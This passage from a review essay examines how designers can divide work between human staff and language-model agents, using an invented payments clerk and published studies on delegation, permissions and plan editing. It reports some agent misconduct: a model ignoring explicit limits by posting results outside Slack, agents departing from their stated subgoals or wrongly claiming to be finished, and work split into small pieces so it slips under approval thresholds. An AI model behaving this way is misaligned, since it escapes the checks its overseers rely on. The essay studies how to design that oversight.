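Suppose the designers let the agent do the task with the clerk's support. The clerk then has to see the payment and both customers' records. The clerk also has to be able to rely on the agent to ask before it changes either account, and the clerk's answer has to determine which account it changes. If instead the clerk does the task with the agent's support, the clerk needs a quick way to request records, and the agent needs to know when the clerk has finished.

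This goes further than the Fitts list, which would only have given the subtask to the clerk. But before filling in the table, the analyst needs a task analysis and knowledge of the team and its surroundings. For example, nobody could write this row until they knew that two customers might share a name.

Fong's 2001 robot, which Johnson and colleagues use as an example, suggests a way to reduce this problem. The robot could avoid obstacles but couldn't always determine whether it could drive through one. When it was uncertain, it sent its operator a picture and a yes-or-no question, and if the operator didn't answer in time, the robot decided for itself. Fong had to anticipate this kind of uncertainty, but not each obstacle that would cause it.

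Johnson and colleagues also used coactive design in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each team controlled a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a vehicle and attach a hose to a spigot. The organisers kept details secret, such as the positions of objects. Johnson's team came first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39.

The team first tried to automate picking up the hose by recording a successful attempt as a script and replaying it. The replay often failed because the robot couldn't detect whether it had grasped the hose and the operator had no chance to check. The team then let the operator preview, change, repeat or skip each step. Over the five hose runs in the competition, the operator used about 50 scripts and let half of them run without stepping in. Eight failed, and the team recovered every time.

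The operator gave 99% of the arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1% came through an older method the team had kept, which controlled the joints one by one. Johnson and colleagues say that three of the five runs would have failed without the older method, though it would have looked dispensable from usage counts alone.

The winning team may have had better software or a more skilled operator, since a competition doesn't control for either. The three tasks were also known in advance, even if the details were not. Still, the result gives some reason to think that general ways for an operator to step in, such as pausing the machine or correcting a step, can help with problems that designers did not foresee. Designers could build these for an agent before they know its subtasks.

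### Cognitive work analysis

In cognitive work analysis, the analyst begins with what a system is for and what limits it must respect. One of its main tools is the abstraction hierarchy, which links the system's purpose to the objects that people and machines use. Baber and colleagues made one for their maze. The right-hand column below is an illustration of how designers might do the same for the payments agent:

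| Level | Maze | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Solve the maze | Make the records match what customers paid |
| Values and priorities | Save time, collect many tokens | Be accurate, work quickly, never chase a customer who has paid |
| Functions that serve the purpose | Move through the maze, help teammates | Match payments to invoices, settle disputes |
| Functions of the objects | Enter a gate, collect a token | Search records, change an entry, send an email |
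| Objects | Gates and tokens | Database and email account |

The analyst can see conflicts in such a table before anyone has planned a sequence of tasks. In the maze, an agent may have to leave the shortest route to collect a token. In the payments job, working quickly may lead the agent to demand money from someone who has already paid. The right-hand column doesn't list customers with the same name, but it shows why confusing them would matter.

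*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) gives the fullest argument for starting this way. In emergencies and military operations, people may drop, delay or change tasks, and may need new ones to deal with surprises, so designers cannot prepare for every possibility. But most research on automation, including research on dynamic allocation, has concentrated on one person, one machine and a narrowly defined task. The paper proposes that designers set limits within which people and machines can organise their own work.

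The paper's evidence comes largely from field studies of people. In one study, most of the emergency workers interviewed reported breaking standard procedures to serve the operation's overall aims. On US Navy aircraft carriers, crews moved from a formal hierarchy to informal arrangements when conditions changed, without anyone planning it. The paper acknowledges that such self-organisation can go wrong, but argues that the alternatives often don't work when events move quickly.

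This may not transfer to language-model agents. An experienced firefighter who breaks a procedure usually understands its purpose. Agents sometimes ignore explicit limits for no good reason, as in OpenAI's case of a model that posted its results outside Slack. Designers would therefore probably have to enforce important limits with ordinary software, for instance by withholding access to certain accounts, rather than only describe them to the agent.

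Cognitive work analysis also lets designers allocate larger units of work. Baber and colleagues note that designers can allocate functions at several levels of the hierarchy, and that earlier researchers had allocated the functions that serve the purpose. A company could give "settle disputes" to the clerk and "match payments to invoices" to the agent, whatever subtasks each turned out to involve. But somebody then has to decide whether identifying the customer is part of matching a payment or the start of a dispute. If the agent decides, it still controls the boundary between its work and the clerk's.

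### Choosing among trade-offs

Roth and colleagues reviewed methods of function allocation in 2019. According to Baber and colleagues, the review concluded that allocation is fundamentally about exploring trade-offs among alternatives. An analyst can therefore consider one new subtask without first completing a table of all the others.

For example, suppose the payments agent has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong customer, and a mistake costs £50. The expected cost of leaving the choice to the agent is £10. If the clerk has a 4% chance of making the same mistake and uses £5 worth of time, the expected cost of asking the clerk is £2 + £5 = £7, so the agent should ask. If the clerk is busy and the delay costs another £4, the total is £11 and the agent should decide alone.

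These figures are invented, and a real company would seldom have them. Price made the same objection to the Fitts list. The cost of the delay also depends on how many other questions the agent will send to the clerk that day. Nobody can know that cost exactly while the agent is still creating subtasks, so deciding about even one subtask involves guessing about the rest.

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* describes another study by Roth and colleagues, which shows why people may need to influence the options as well as choose among them. In military transport scheduling, the machine's options were usually out of date because circumstances, including the commander's priorities, had changed. When people could adjust the machine's settings and add their own options, they considered a wider range than they might have found alone.

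### Decision points and responsibility points

Researchers in this tradition have recently turned to responsibility for what AI systems do. In *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025) use cognitive work analysis to find where responsibility for consequences might lie. They propose that analysts identify decision points and responsibility points as well as the allocation of functions. A decision point is where a person or machine has a choice of action, and a responsibility point is where that person or machine identifies the consequences of their decisions.

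For the payments agent, choosing between the two customers would be a decision point. Considering what would happen if it marked the wrong account as paid would be a responsibility point. Applying the idea here is an inference, but it seems a good fit because designers can foresee many of the consequences without foreseeing the choices that lead to them. The company can decide beforehand who answers for a change to a customer's account, however the agent comes to make it.

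Assigning responsibility for what an AI system does creates further work. In *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026) argue that nobody can give responsibility to an AI system, so designers have to build human oversight into the organisation around it. In their example of an AI system that schedules road maintenance, highway engineers might need a new role confirming its schedule, or traffic managers might take on scheduling as well. Either change could require more coordination with other staff. The payments clerk would similarly need time set aside to check accounts, and enough information to notice a mistake.

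### Two methods proposed for AI

Some new methods for AI still begin with the tasks. In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which a team of domain experts, human-factors specialists and AI experts first observes and interviews people to learn how they actually do a job. The team lists every subtask, what people need to know for it and how they learn it. It then considers which AI functions might support or replace people on each subtask, and revises those functions until the people have a role they can realistically perform. The team designs the interface only after this, because a good interface can't fix a role that people can't perform.

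Their invented example is a heating and ventilation company that wants AI to help prepare quotations. If the AI analysed the project data and wrote the requirements, employees might no longer understand a building well enough to check those requirements or plan its heating system. The final design therefore uses no AI for the analysis. For the planning, employees propose systems and the AI lists evidence for and against each.

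The method suits an AI function that fits into an existing subtask. It suits an agent less well, because a list made by observing people would miss many of the agent's smaller steps, as Wang and colleagues' comparison suggests. Zinsli and colleagues are still evaluating the method, but a company could use some of their criteria without a list. They rate a role as poor if people seldom use the knowledge it depends on, or gain little experience to learn from. After three months with the payments agent, a manager could check how many disputes the clerk had handled from start to finish. If the clerk had seen only those the agent gave up on, they might be losing the knowledge needed to handle them.

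*From Task to Intentionality Automation* (Simões-Marques, 2026) starts with outcomes and constraints, which the user manages instead of individual steps. The paper's two concerns are that an agent may take many steps without giving its user feedback, and that it may sound so fluent that the user feels more in control than they are.

Simões-Marques proposes a display based on an abstraction hierarchy. The user would see the agent's current subgoals instead of a message that it is "processing", with links up to the purpose they serve and down to the tools and data the agent is using. At checkpoints, the agent would need approval for its subgoals before acting on them. The agent would also show how certain it was and ask for clarification when it was unsure what the user wanted.

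This method requires the least advance knowledge of tasks. Designers need to know the purpose, the constraints and the tools, and the agent adds its subgoals to the display as it writes them. The argument is based on published research and on risks in cybersecurity and health care, so it is less clear how well people would use such a display in practice. Simões-Marques acknowledges that supervising agents replaces the effort of doing a task with that of monitoring, which people are bad at over long periods, as Fitts and his colleagues warned in 1951. The display could also mislead people if the agent departed from its stated subgoals, a common kind of complaint in Mittal and colleagues' study.

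### What designers could do without a task list

No study described here has tested these methods together on an agent that defines its own subtasks. The table gives an inference about when someone could carry out each part of the analysis:

| Part of the analysis | When someone could do it |
|---|---|
| State the purpose, the values at stake and the limits | Before the agent starts |
| Decide who answers for serious consequences | Before the agent starts, for those that designers can foresee |
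| Build ways to observe, predict and direct the agent | Before the agent starts, with changes after trials |
| Rate who could do a subtask or help with it | Once the agent has written the subtask |
| Check whether a person's work is manageable and coherent | After enough runs to show a pattern |
| Compare allocations of the whole job | Only for the tasks already known |

Rating each subtask is the closest step to using the Fitts list and the hardest to fit into an agent's work. Human-factors specialists usually rate tasks in workshops over days or weeks, while an agent may write a subtask and start on it within seconds. A clerk could rate each subtask as it appeared, but at a minute each, rating 30 would take half an hour before the agent had done any of them.

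The agent could also fill in the table itself. Fong's robot did something similar when it decided it was unsure about an obstacle, although it had to recognise only one kind of doubt. A language-model agent would have to judge its own reliability on every kind of subtask, including some that nobody had tested. If it were overconfident about the two customers with the same name, it would rate itself green and not ask the clerk.

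## Can rules about kinds of subtask replace a list of tasks?

The payments agent's designers could foresee that some subtasks would be impossible to undo and that others would be easy to check, even though nobody could foresee that the agent would have to tell apart two customers with the same name. If the designers decide in advance what should happen to each kind of subtask, they may not need a list of subtasks.

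### Properties that every subtask has

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe eleven characteristics of a task that matter when someone delegates it. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, have in mind large networks in which people and agents pass work to one another. Their list includes complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, the resources required, legal and other constraints, and how much background information the worker needs. Verifiability, reversibility, criticality and subjectivity bear most directly on who should do a task or approve it:

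| Property | Question to ask | What Tomašev and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | How hard is it to check the result? | Check automatically where possible, as with a mathematical proof. Otherwise use a highly trusted worker or pay for close oversight. |
| Reversibility | Can someone undo the effects? | Control the sending of an email more strictly than the drafting of one. |
| Criticality | How bad would a failure be? | Give access only for the task in hand, with human approval where appropriate. |
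| Subjectivity | Is success a matter of preference? | Have a person say what they want and comment on drafts. |

Applied to the payments agent, with ratings invented for illustration, the properties might lead to rules like these:

| New subtask | Can someone check it? | Can someone undo it? | How bad is a mistake? | Is it a matter of preference? | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelt supplier's name | Yes | Yes | Minor | No | Agent does it |
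| Find out which of two customers paid | Yes, by phoning them | Yes, until someone acts on it | Moderate | No | Agent does it and records its evidence |
| Send the other customer a final demand | Partly | No | Serious if they have paid | Partly | Agent drafts it, clerk approves it |
| Decide whether to forgive a loyal customer's late fee | No agreed test | Not easily, once the customer knows | Minor | Yes | Clerk decides |

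The designers could write the rules in the last column without having thought of any of the subtasks in the first column. The rules should also stay useful for longer than the Fitts list, because better language models don't make actions such as sending an email easier to undo.

The properties that make these rules durable are of little help in judging who would do a subtask better. A final demand, for example, is irreversible whether the clerk or the agent sends it. The rules therefore mainly determine who may act without asking, and a company still needs some evidence of performance to decide who should do the work. Performance also matters when the clerk only approves the work, because approval is useful only if the clerk would notice a mistake.

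### Splitting a task until someone can check it

Tomašev and colleagues also use verifiability to decide how far to break a task down. Under their rule, which they call "contract-first decomposition", a person or agent should delegate a task only if there is a precise way to check the result. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the person or agent splits the task and applies the same rule to each part. The splitting stops when every part has an available check, such as an automated test for a piece of software.

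In Annett and Duncan's method, the analyst stops splitting a task when the risk of error is acceptable. Prasad and colleagues' program stops when the executor reports success. Under contract-first decomposition, the executor's report isn't enough to stop splitting, which helps with agents that wrongly believe they have finished.

For example, "settle the dispute with this supplier" has no obvious test. The agent could split it into finding the signed order, comparing the agreed price with the invoice, and deciding whether to accept the supplier's reason for charging more. A program can check the order number and the arithmetic but not the decision, and splitting the decision further probably wouldn't help.

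The rule therefore can't always end as Tomašev and colleagues describe. They partly allow for this elsewhere in the framework by having people specify what they want from highly subjective tasks and having panels of human experts or AI agents settle disagreements about results. They also expect whoever divides the work to mark some subtasks for people. In the supplier example, splitting still helps somewhat because it separates a small decision for the clerk from a larger amount of work that a program can check.

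Tomašev and colleagues suggest that short, predictable, low-stakes tasks should bypass the whole procedure, since arranging and checking them could take more effort than the tasks are worth. They also suggest sometimes giving people work that an agent would otherwise do, to keep their skills from fading.

### A small test with coding agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose the framework but report no experiment on any part of it. Others have begun to adopt contract-first decomposition. *DelegateEval* (2026), for instance, extends it to evaluating platforms for personal service agents. But the most relevant measurements come from a pilot study of a narrower idea.

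In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) gave two Claude models ten small programming tasks, such as fixing a faulty date filter. In some runs, the agent received a request like one a colleague might write. In others, it received a contract that stated the objective, the files it could change, the commands it could use, and the evidence it had to return. Three other instances of a Claude model then reviewed each result without knowing which instructions the agent had received.

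The contracts made the work easier to review, though they could not make it more correct because all 64 runs passed hidden tests. The average rating for evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5, improving in 22 of 30 matched pairs and falling in none. No agent with an ordinary request listed the known limitations of its work, while 80% of those with a contract did. The runs with contracts took 38% longer and used 13% more tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

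This suggests that verifiability depends on what the agent has to hand back as well as on the task. If designers require the payments agent to record the bank reference it used to identify a customer, the clerk can check its choice in seconds. But Schmalbach chose all the tasks in advance, and no agent had to keep splitting a task until its parts were checkable. The reviewers were language models from the same family as the agents, so the study doesn't show whether people would find the work easier to review.

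### Permissions on actions

Agents already work under a simpler version of these rules, which applies to actions instead of subtasks. A company might let an agent read any invoice, for example, but require approval before it makes a payment or deletes a record. Designers know which tools they have connected, so they can write these permissions before the agent has written a single subtask:

| Action | Permission |
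|---|---|
| Read an invoice or a customer's record | Always allowed |
| Draft an email | Always allowed |
| Change an entry | Allowed if the system keeps the old version |
| Send an email outside the company | Allowed for standard reminders, approval for anything else |
| Make a payment | Approval above a set amount |
| Delete a record | Always needs approval |

Ordinary software can enforce most of this table. Even if the agent describes a deletion as tidying up, the database still receives a delete command, which the software can hold until the clerk approves it. Cognitive work analysis led to a similar conclusion, that software should enforce important limits.

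Permissions can also be more specific than allowing or forbidding a whole tool. Tomašev and colleagues want them to cover particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a database without changing them. An agent that passes a subtask to another agent should pass on only the access that subtask needs. For high-stakes work, access should last only as long as the task. They complain that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has no built-in way to set such limits and gives a caller either the whole tool or none of it.

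Some distinctions are hard for software to check. It can easily read the amount of a payment, but it can't easily tell whether an email concedes a dispute. The row for outside emails above works only if the company has standard reminders that the software can recognise by their exact wording. A tool for running programs is harder still, because "run a program" is a single entry on the list of actions but could do almost anything the computer allows, so designers who have the list still know little about what the agent will do. This case is not unusual, since the agents that Wang and colleagues studied wrote programs for nearly everything.

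### Who decides what kind of subtask it is

A rule about irreversible subtasks has no effect unless someone identifies which subtasks are irreversible. When software can't tell from the action alone, the agent often has to judge, because it wrote the subtask and no one else has read it. In Tomašev and colleagues' framework, whoever delegates a task assesses its properties, and the delegator may also be an agent.

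The agent can misclassify a subtask even if it isn't trying to avoid supervision. It might treat "tell the customer their balance" as routine information, although a customer who receives the wrong balance may pay a bill twice. An overconfident agent could also wrongly conclude that nobody needs to check its work.

Experts don't agree closely about such questions either. For a survey of American jobs, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 52 AI experts how much human involvement various tasks needed. The experts' agreement was 0.51, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Reversibility may be easier to judge than the need for human involvement, but the experts had the advantage of fixed, written task descriptions.

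Designers could tell the agent to ask whenever it is unsure, but then the clerk may get too many requests. Suppose a month's work includes 200 subtasks, of which 10 are irreversible. An agent that recognises 90% of the irreversible ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will send the clerk 9 + 19 = 28 requests and miss one irreversible subtask. If the designers make the agent cautious enough to catch all 10, and it then flags 40% of the rest, the clerk gets 86 requests, 76 of them false alarms.

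These rates are invented, but the pattern is common wherever dangerous cases are rare. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving them without real thought. The clerk could then approve the tenth irreversible subtask as automatically as the false alarms, and the company would gain nothing from using the more cautious agent.

### Five payments of $3,000

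Even when every subtask is classified correctly, the rules can miss something about the whole job, such as its total cost. Suppose a company requires approval for any payment above $10,000. An agent that makes five payments of $3,000 each never needs approval, although it has spent $15,000. This can happen without any attempt to evade the rule, for example if the supplier sent five invoices or the agent created one subtask for each delivery.

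Other properties can disappear in the same way. A clerk can undo one wrong change of address in a minute, so the change is reversible, but undoing 5,000 would take about 83 hours. Each of the five payments might correctly match its invoice even though the company had ordered the goods only once. Tomašev and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which someone breaks a harmful project into pieces that look innocent, and the harm becomes visible only when the results are combined.

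Contract-first decomposition could make this worse, although Tomašev and colleagues don't draw the connection. Smaller pieces are often easier to check, but each also tends to involve less money and do less damage, so more of them fall below any given threshold. As with the batches of invoices earlier, whoever divides the work affects which parts of it the rule covers.

One natural response is to limit the total. With a monthly limit of $10,000 per supplier, the agent could make three of the payments, but the fourth would bring the total to $12,000 and need approval. Some payment systems already support such limits. Under AP2, a standard for payments by agents, a person or company authorises an agent to spend money by issuing a signed "mandate", which Tomašev and colleagues note can cap the possible loss.

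But the clerk in this example learns of the spending only after $9,000 has gone. The company also has to choose what to add up. A limit per supplier would miss payments to two suppliers with the same owner. A single limit for all suppliers would catch them, but if the company pays 200 ordinary $300 invoices a month, the first 33 would total $9,900 and the other 167 would need approval. And some harms have no total to limit. An agent could give a stranger several answers that are harmless separately but together reveal something confidential.

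A person could instead review the whole plan, where the five payments would appear together. This covers harms that can't be expressed as a sum, but the agent has to wait while the person reads everything. The person also has to review the plan again when it changes, as it often did in Koh and colleagues' tests.

*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) takes a more mathematical approach. Its software starts with a requirement on an entire robot and what the fixed components guarantee, then computes what the controller must do for the robot to meet that requirement. An evaluator then scores the result against the same formulas the agent received.

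The same reasoning could give the payments agent a limit. If the company may spend $15,000 a month and a separate program spends up to $5,000 of that on rent, the agent's payments must total no more than $10,000, however it divides them. This would help only with requirements that someone can write as a formula, which is easy for a spending limit but hard for "treat loyal customers fairly".

### Categories that people can tell apart

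When people hand over work by kind, they also have to recognise the kinds. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models this mathematically. A person and a machine each see only some of the facts about a decision. The person sorts decisions into the categories they can tell apart and compares the machine's average performance in each category with their own. They then either decide themselves or leave the decision to the machine without reviewing its choice. The designer tries to build the machine that gives the best combined result.

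In the simplest version, the person sees one yes-or-no fact and the machine sees another, which makes four equally likely situations. The story here is invented, but the numbers are a case of their example. A clerk and an agent decide how many extra days to give a customer who has missed a payment deadline. Only the clerk knows whether the customer is new or long-standing, and only the agent knows whether the bank made an error. The right answers are:

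| | No bank error | Bank error |
|---|---|---|
| New customer | 0 days | 1 day |
| Long-standing customer | 0 days | 10 days |

The penalty for a wrong answer is the square of the error, so being two days out costs four points. The clerk does best by choosing the average for each kind of customer, which is half a day for new ones and five days for long-standing ones. An agent designed for all customers does best with the average for each bank result: no extra days without an error and 5.5 days with one. An agent designed only for long-standing customers would give 0 and 10 days. Their average penalties are:

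| Who decides | New customers | Long-standing customers | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 0.25 | 25 | 12.625 |
| Agent designed for all customers | 10.125 | 10.125 | 10.125 |
| Agent designed for long-standing customers | 40.5 | 0 | 20.25 |

With either agent, the clerk keeps the new customers and hands over the long-standing ones. The team's average penalty is (0.25 + 10.125) ÷ 2, or about 5.19, if the agent was designed for all customers, and (0.25 + 0) ÷ 2, or 0.125, if it was designed for long-standing ones. The agent that does worst on its own is therefore by far the better partner. In a larger example with four categories each for the person and the machine, Greenwood and colleagues reduce the team's penalty from 54.5 to 5.33 in the same way.

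The result depends on the clerk's ability to tell the customers apart. By the same arithmetic, a new clerk who couldn't would average a penalty of about 17.7 when deciding alone. This clerk should hand everything to the agent designed for all customers rather than the specialised one. A company that writes rules about kinds of subtask should therefore test an agent on the cases people will actually send it, and test it again if different people start sending them.

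Greenwood and colleagues prove that no efficient method can always find the best machine, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. With 20 categories, there are more than a million possible sets of categories to hand over. Designers could instead release a general machine, see where people use it, redesign it for those cases and repeat. This process can settle on an inferior design, but in simulations of simple problems with many facts to observe, it came close to the best. A company that only wanted people to use its machine as often as possible might choose a worse design.

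Greenwood and colleagues contrast their work with function allocation, which they describe as a qualitative process. But their numbers depend on the strong assumptions that the person knows how well both parties perform in every category and that each case involves a single, clearly defined decision. An agent that writes its own subtasks could keep giving the clerk decisions that fit none of the familiar categories, and the clerk would have no record of how well the agent handles them.

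### What people want to keep

A company could also base its rules on what people want to do themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered one imaginary situation from each of nine areas of life and rated, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task.

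Travel had the highest average (2.40), followed by communication (2.37), while mental health and emotional support had the lowest (1.51). Across all areas, people wanted to hand over the entire task in 15.0% of cases and none of it in 16.0%. Opinion on personal finance was particularly divided, with 17.0% of answers in favor of handing over the entire task and 18.7% in favor of handing over none of it, so a single rule about money would leave many people dissatisfied.

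These preferences don't follow reversibility very closely. Tomašev and colleagues give sending an email as an example of an irreversible act, yet communication was the area in which people most often wanted to hand over everything. People also cared about whether doing a task themselves makes life more fulfilling, which isn't one of the eleven characteristics. Those who worried about losing this wanted less automation, but the link was much weaker than the one with trust. After adjustment for other factors, people with the highest level of worry wanted about 0.3 points less automation than those with the lowest, while people with the highest level of trust wanted about 1.9 points more than those with the lowest.

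Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI system to do much of the work while they keep authority over important decisions. One participant wanted the AI to arrange appointments but ask for approval before confirming any. However, only 8.8% of the written answers included an explicit request to keep review, approval or final control. Far more included a request for help or collaboration (66.2%) or for the AI to carry out the task itself (48.0%), and an answer could count in both groups. People may have taken their final say for granted, but the answers are weaker evidence for approval rules than the conclusion suggests. The situations were also hypothetical, and people might want more control after an agent had made a serious mistake.

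Shao and colleagues asked similar questions about paid work in early 2025. Their survey covered 1,500 workers in 104 occupations and 844 tasks from a US government database. Workers rated each task on the Human Agency Scale:

| Level | Who is involved |
|---|---|
| H1 | The agent does the whole task alone |
| H2 | The agent needs a little human input to do its best |
| H3 | The person and agent are equal partners and do better together than either alone |
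| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | The agent can't work without continuous human involvement |

Workers were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks, and their most common reason for wanting automation was to free time for more valuable work. Equal partnership was the most common choice in 45.2% of occupations. Workers generally wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. But workers rated how much collaboration "would be needed" to do the task effectively, so their ratings mix what they wanted with what they thought an agent could manage.

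A company would also struggle to turn these ratings into rules for an agent's subtasks, because each rating covers a whole task with a fixed description. One task for credit analysts is to study credit data and financial statements to work out the risk of lending money. Shao and colleagues note that this involves analysing data, evaluating risk and making a decision. A worker who chose equal partnership might want to share every step, or might want the agent to do all the analysis and leave the decision to them. An agent that split the task into 12 subtasks could not tell from the rating which ones the worker wanted to keep.

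## Can people set the division of work by editing the agent's plan?

The credit analyst could solve this problem by reading the 12 subtasks and marking the ones to keep. In several recent systems, the agent proposes a list of subtasks, and a person edits the list and decides who does each item, either before or during the work. Engineers then don't need to know the subtasks at design time, because someone who knows the job allocates them once they exist.

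With an agent, breaking down the goal becomes another function to allocate. In the classical procedure, the analyst always did this, so there was no need to decide who would. Now the person can write the subtasks, the agent can write them, or the person can call a plan by name and have the agent fill it in, as in a playbook. The systems in this section use a fourth option, where the agent drafts the subtasks and the person edits them.

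Trumpler and colleagues also treat the writing of tasks as work that can pass from person to agent, and they propose a way to measure how much of it has passed. Their "initiative rate" is the share of tasks that the agent generated, and their "consultation rate" is the share on which it consulted someone. The two combine into an autonomy score:

score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate), where w₁ + w₂ = 1

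If the payments agent wrote 15 of a month's 20 tasks and consulted the clerk about four, the rates would be 0.75 and 0.2, and the score with equal weights would be 0.775. But the formula has no term for collaboration, so it doesn't deal well with a subtask that the agent drafted and the clerk rewrote.

### A plan that both can edit

Feng, August and colleagues (2026), in *Cocoa*, built an agent into a document editor for scientific researchers. It works like this:

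1. The researcher highlights a question in their project notes. The agent reads the document and offers a few different plans for answering it.
2. The researcher picks a plan, which appears in the document as a bulleted list. They can rewrite, add or delete steps as they would in any other list.
3. A switch on each step assigns it to the researcher or the agent. The agent's draft already includes an assignment for every step.
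4. If an edit makes the later steps incoherent, the agent replaces them.
5. The agent works through the list, either continuously or one step at a time. When it reaches a step that belongs to the researcher, it stops and waits.
6. The researcher can correct the output of any step, for example by removing irrelevant papers from a list, and run the later steps again. They can also return to the plan and change a step or who does it.

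Because of the last step, the researcher doesn't have to settle the whole allocation at the start. After seeing a promising list of papers, for example, they can decide to read the papers themselves instead of having the agent summarise them. In the earlier notation, the researcher can choose a new allocation aₖ whenever the set of subtasks Tₖ changes.

### What people kept for themselves

Before building Cocoa, Feng and colleagues interviewed nine doctoral students about their projects and had them try an early mock-up. The students wanted help finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning and synthesis themselves. One said ideas came from reading and tinkering, and another worried about losing a sense of ownership. The researchers used these preferences to set Cocoa's default assignments.

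In late 2024, 16 researchers tried Cocoa in a laboratory study. Each used Cocoa for one question from their own project and an ordinary chat window for another. Both used the same agent, running GPT-4o. Most gave every step to the agent, including the higher-level steps that Cocoa had assigned to the user by default. Some were curious what the agent would do, and others said they would do more steps themselves if they had more time.

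Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, with a target of at least 90 minutes in total. They assigned themselves more steps than participants had in the laboratory, including deciding on strategy, developing arguments, running experiments and reading papers closely. Feng and colleagues think this was because they knew the agent better and had more opportunity to consider which steps they wanted. One participant often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation, and they didn't trust the agent with that. Another said they would have given the agent more work at an earlier stage of the project.

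The researchers don't report how many steps participants kept during the week, so the size of the change is unclear. The seven had also agreed to continue after the laboratory study, so they may have liked Cocoa more than the others did. Still, a company that watched its clerks edit plans for one afternoon could easily draw the wrong conclusion, because clerks who gave every dispute to the payments agent might only be finding out what it could do.

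Participants in the laboratory rated Cocoa easier to steer than the chat window, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3. Their ratings of the two systems did not differ significantly for ease of use or usefulness of the results. The study therefore supports plan editing as a way to give people control, but not as a way to get better results.

### Does editing improve the results?

Microsoft's Magentic-UI is a similar system for tasks on the web. Its orchestrator writes a plan in which each step has a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user counts as one of the agents, but the orchestrator is instructed to try the others first. The user can edit the plan, ask for a new one or press "Accept Plan".

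Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested the *Magentic-UI* system on 162 questions that could require web searches, files and calculations. Running on GPT-4o without a user, it answered 30.3% correctly. The researchers then added a simulated user, a second language model that had a human-written plan for each question. The simulated user commented on the agent's plan, helped when the agent was stuck and gave an answer if the agent had none. Accuracy rose to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help on only 10% of the questions.

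This is weak evidence about plan editing by people. The simulated user had a worked solution, which few real users would have, and it supplied the final answer to 18% of the questions. The test also combined comments on the plan with help during the work, so it doesn't show how much the comments contributed.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested letting people edit an agent's plan separately from letting them correct its actions. The researchers gave each of 248 participants six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, with an agent running GPT-3.5. About half of the participants could edit the agent's plan before it started, while the rest had to use the plan as written. Within each group, about half could check and correct the agent's actions as it worked. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was correct.

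| Task | Quality of the agent's plan (1 to 5) | Quality after editing | Correct results without plan editing | Correct results with plan editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Set an alarm | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
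| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

The ranges cover both the groups that could correct the agent's actions and those that couldn't. Editing the plan made no significant difference to the results overall, but it significantly improved them for the currency exchange and significantly worsened them for the alarm.

The currency plan was flawed because it put two transactions in one step. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but this agent turned each step into a single action, so it left out one of the transactions. Participants could fix the plan by splitting the step in two, but most did not.

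GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current agents probably write better plans. Reviewers would then have fewer flawed plans to fix and more good ones to spoil. If reviewers repair 30% of flawed plans and spoil 5% of good ones, then with 20 flawed plans out of 100, they repair six and spoil four. With only ten flawed plans, they repair three and spoil 4.5 on average, so editing does more harm than good. If f is the share of plans that are flawed, r the chance of repairing a flawed plan and h the chance of spoiling a good one, editing helps only when f × r is greater than (1 − f) × h. This comparison assumes that all errors are equally serious.

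The calculation also leaves out what the person wants. In a separate study, seven of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI edited their plans, usually to add personal preferences. He and colleagues judged results by comparing them with a reference answer, which would miss the benefit of such edits.

Even when the plan had the top rating, the agent got about a third of the tasks wrong. In the Japan task, it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. With the original plan, the success rate was 6% when nobody could correct the agent's actions and 23% when participants could. He et al. conclude that involving people during the work helped more consistently than involving them in the planning.

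### Plausible plans and quick approval

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Those who couldn't edit the plans trusted the flawed ones almost as much as the correct ones. The figures from He and colleagues imply that, depending on the plan, 79% to 97% of them trusted a flawed plan and 81% to 97% trusted a correct one.

Some of that trust was reasonable, because the flawed plan for the credit card bill still led to the right result more than 70% of the time. But at least 80% of these participants trusted the currency plan, which failed every time. Participants who could edit the plans were no better at judging which ones to trust. He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear structure made them look right, and one participant mostly left the plans unedited because "they looked fine".

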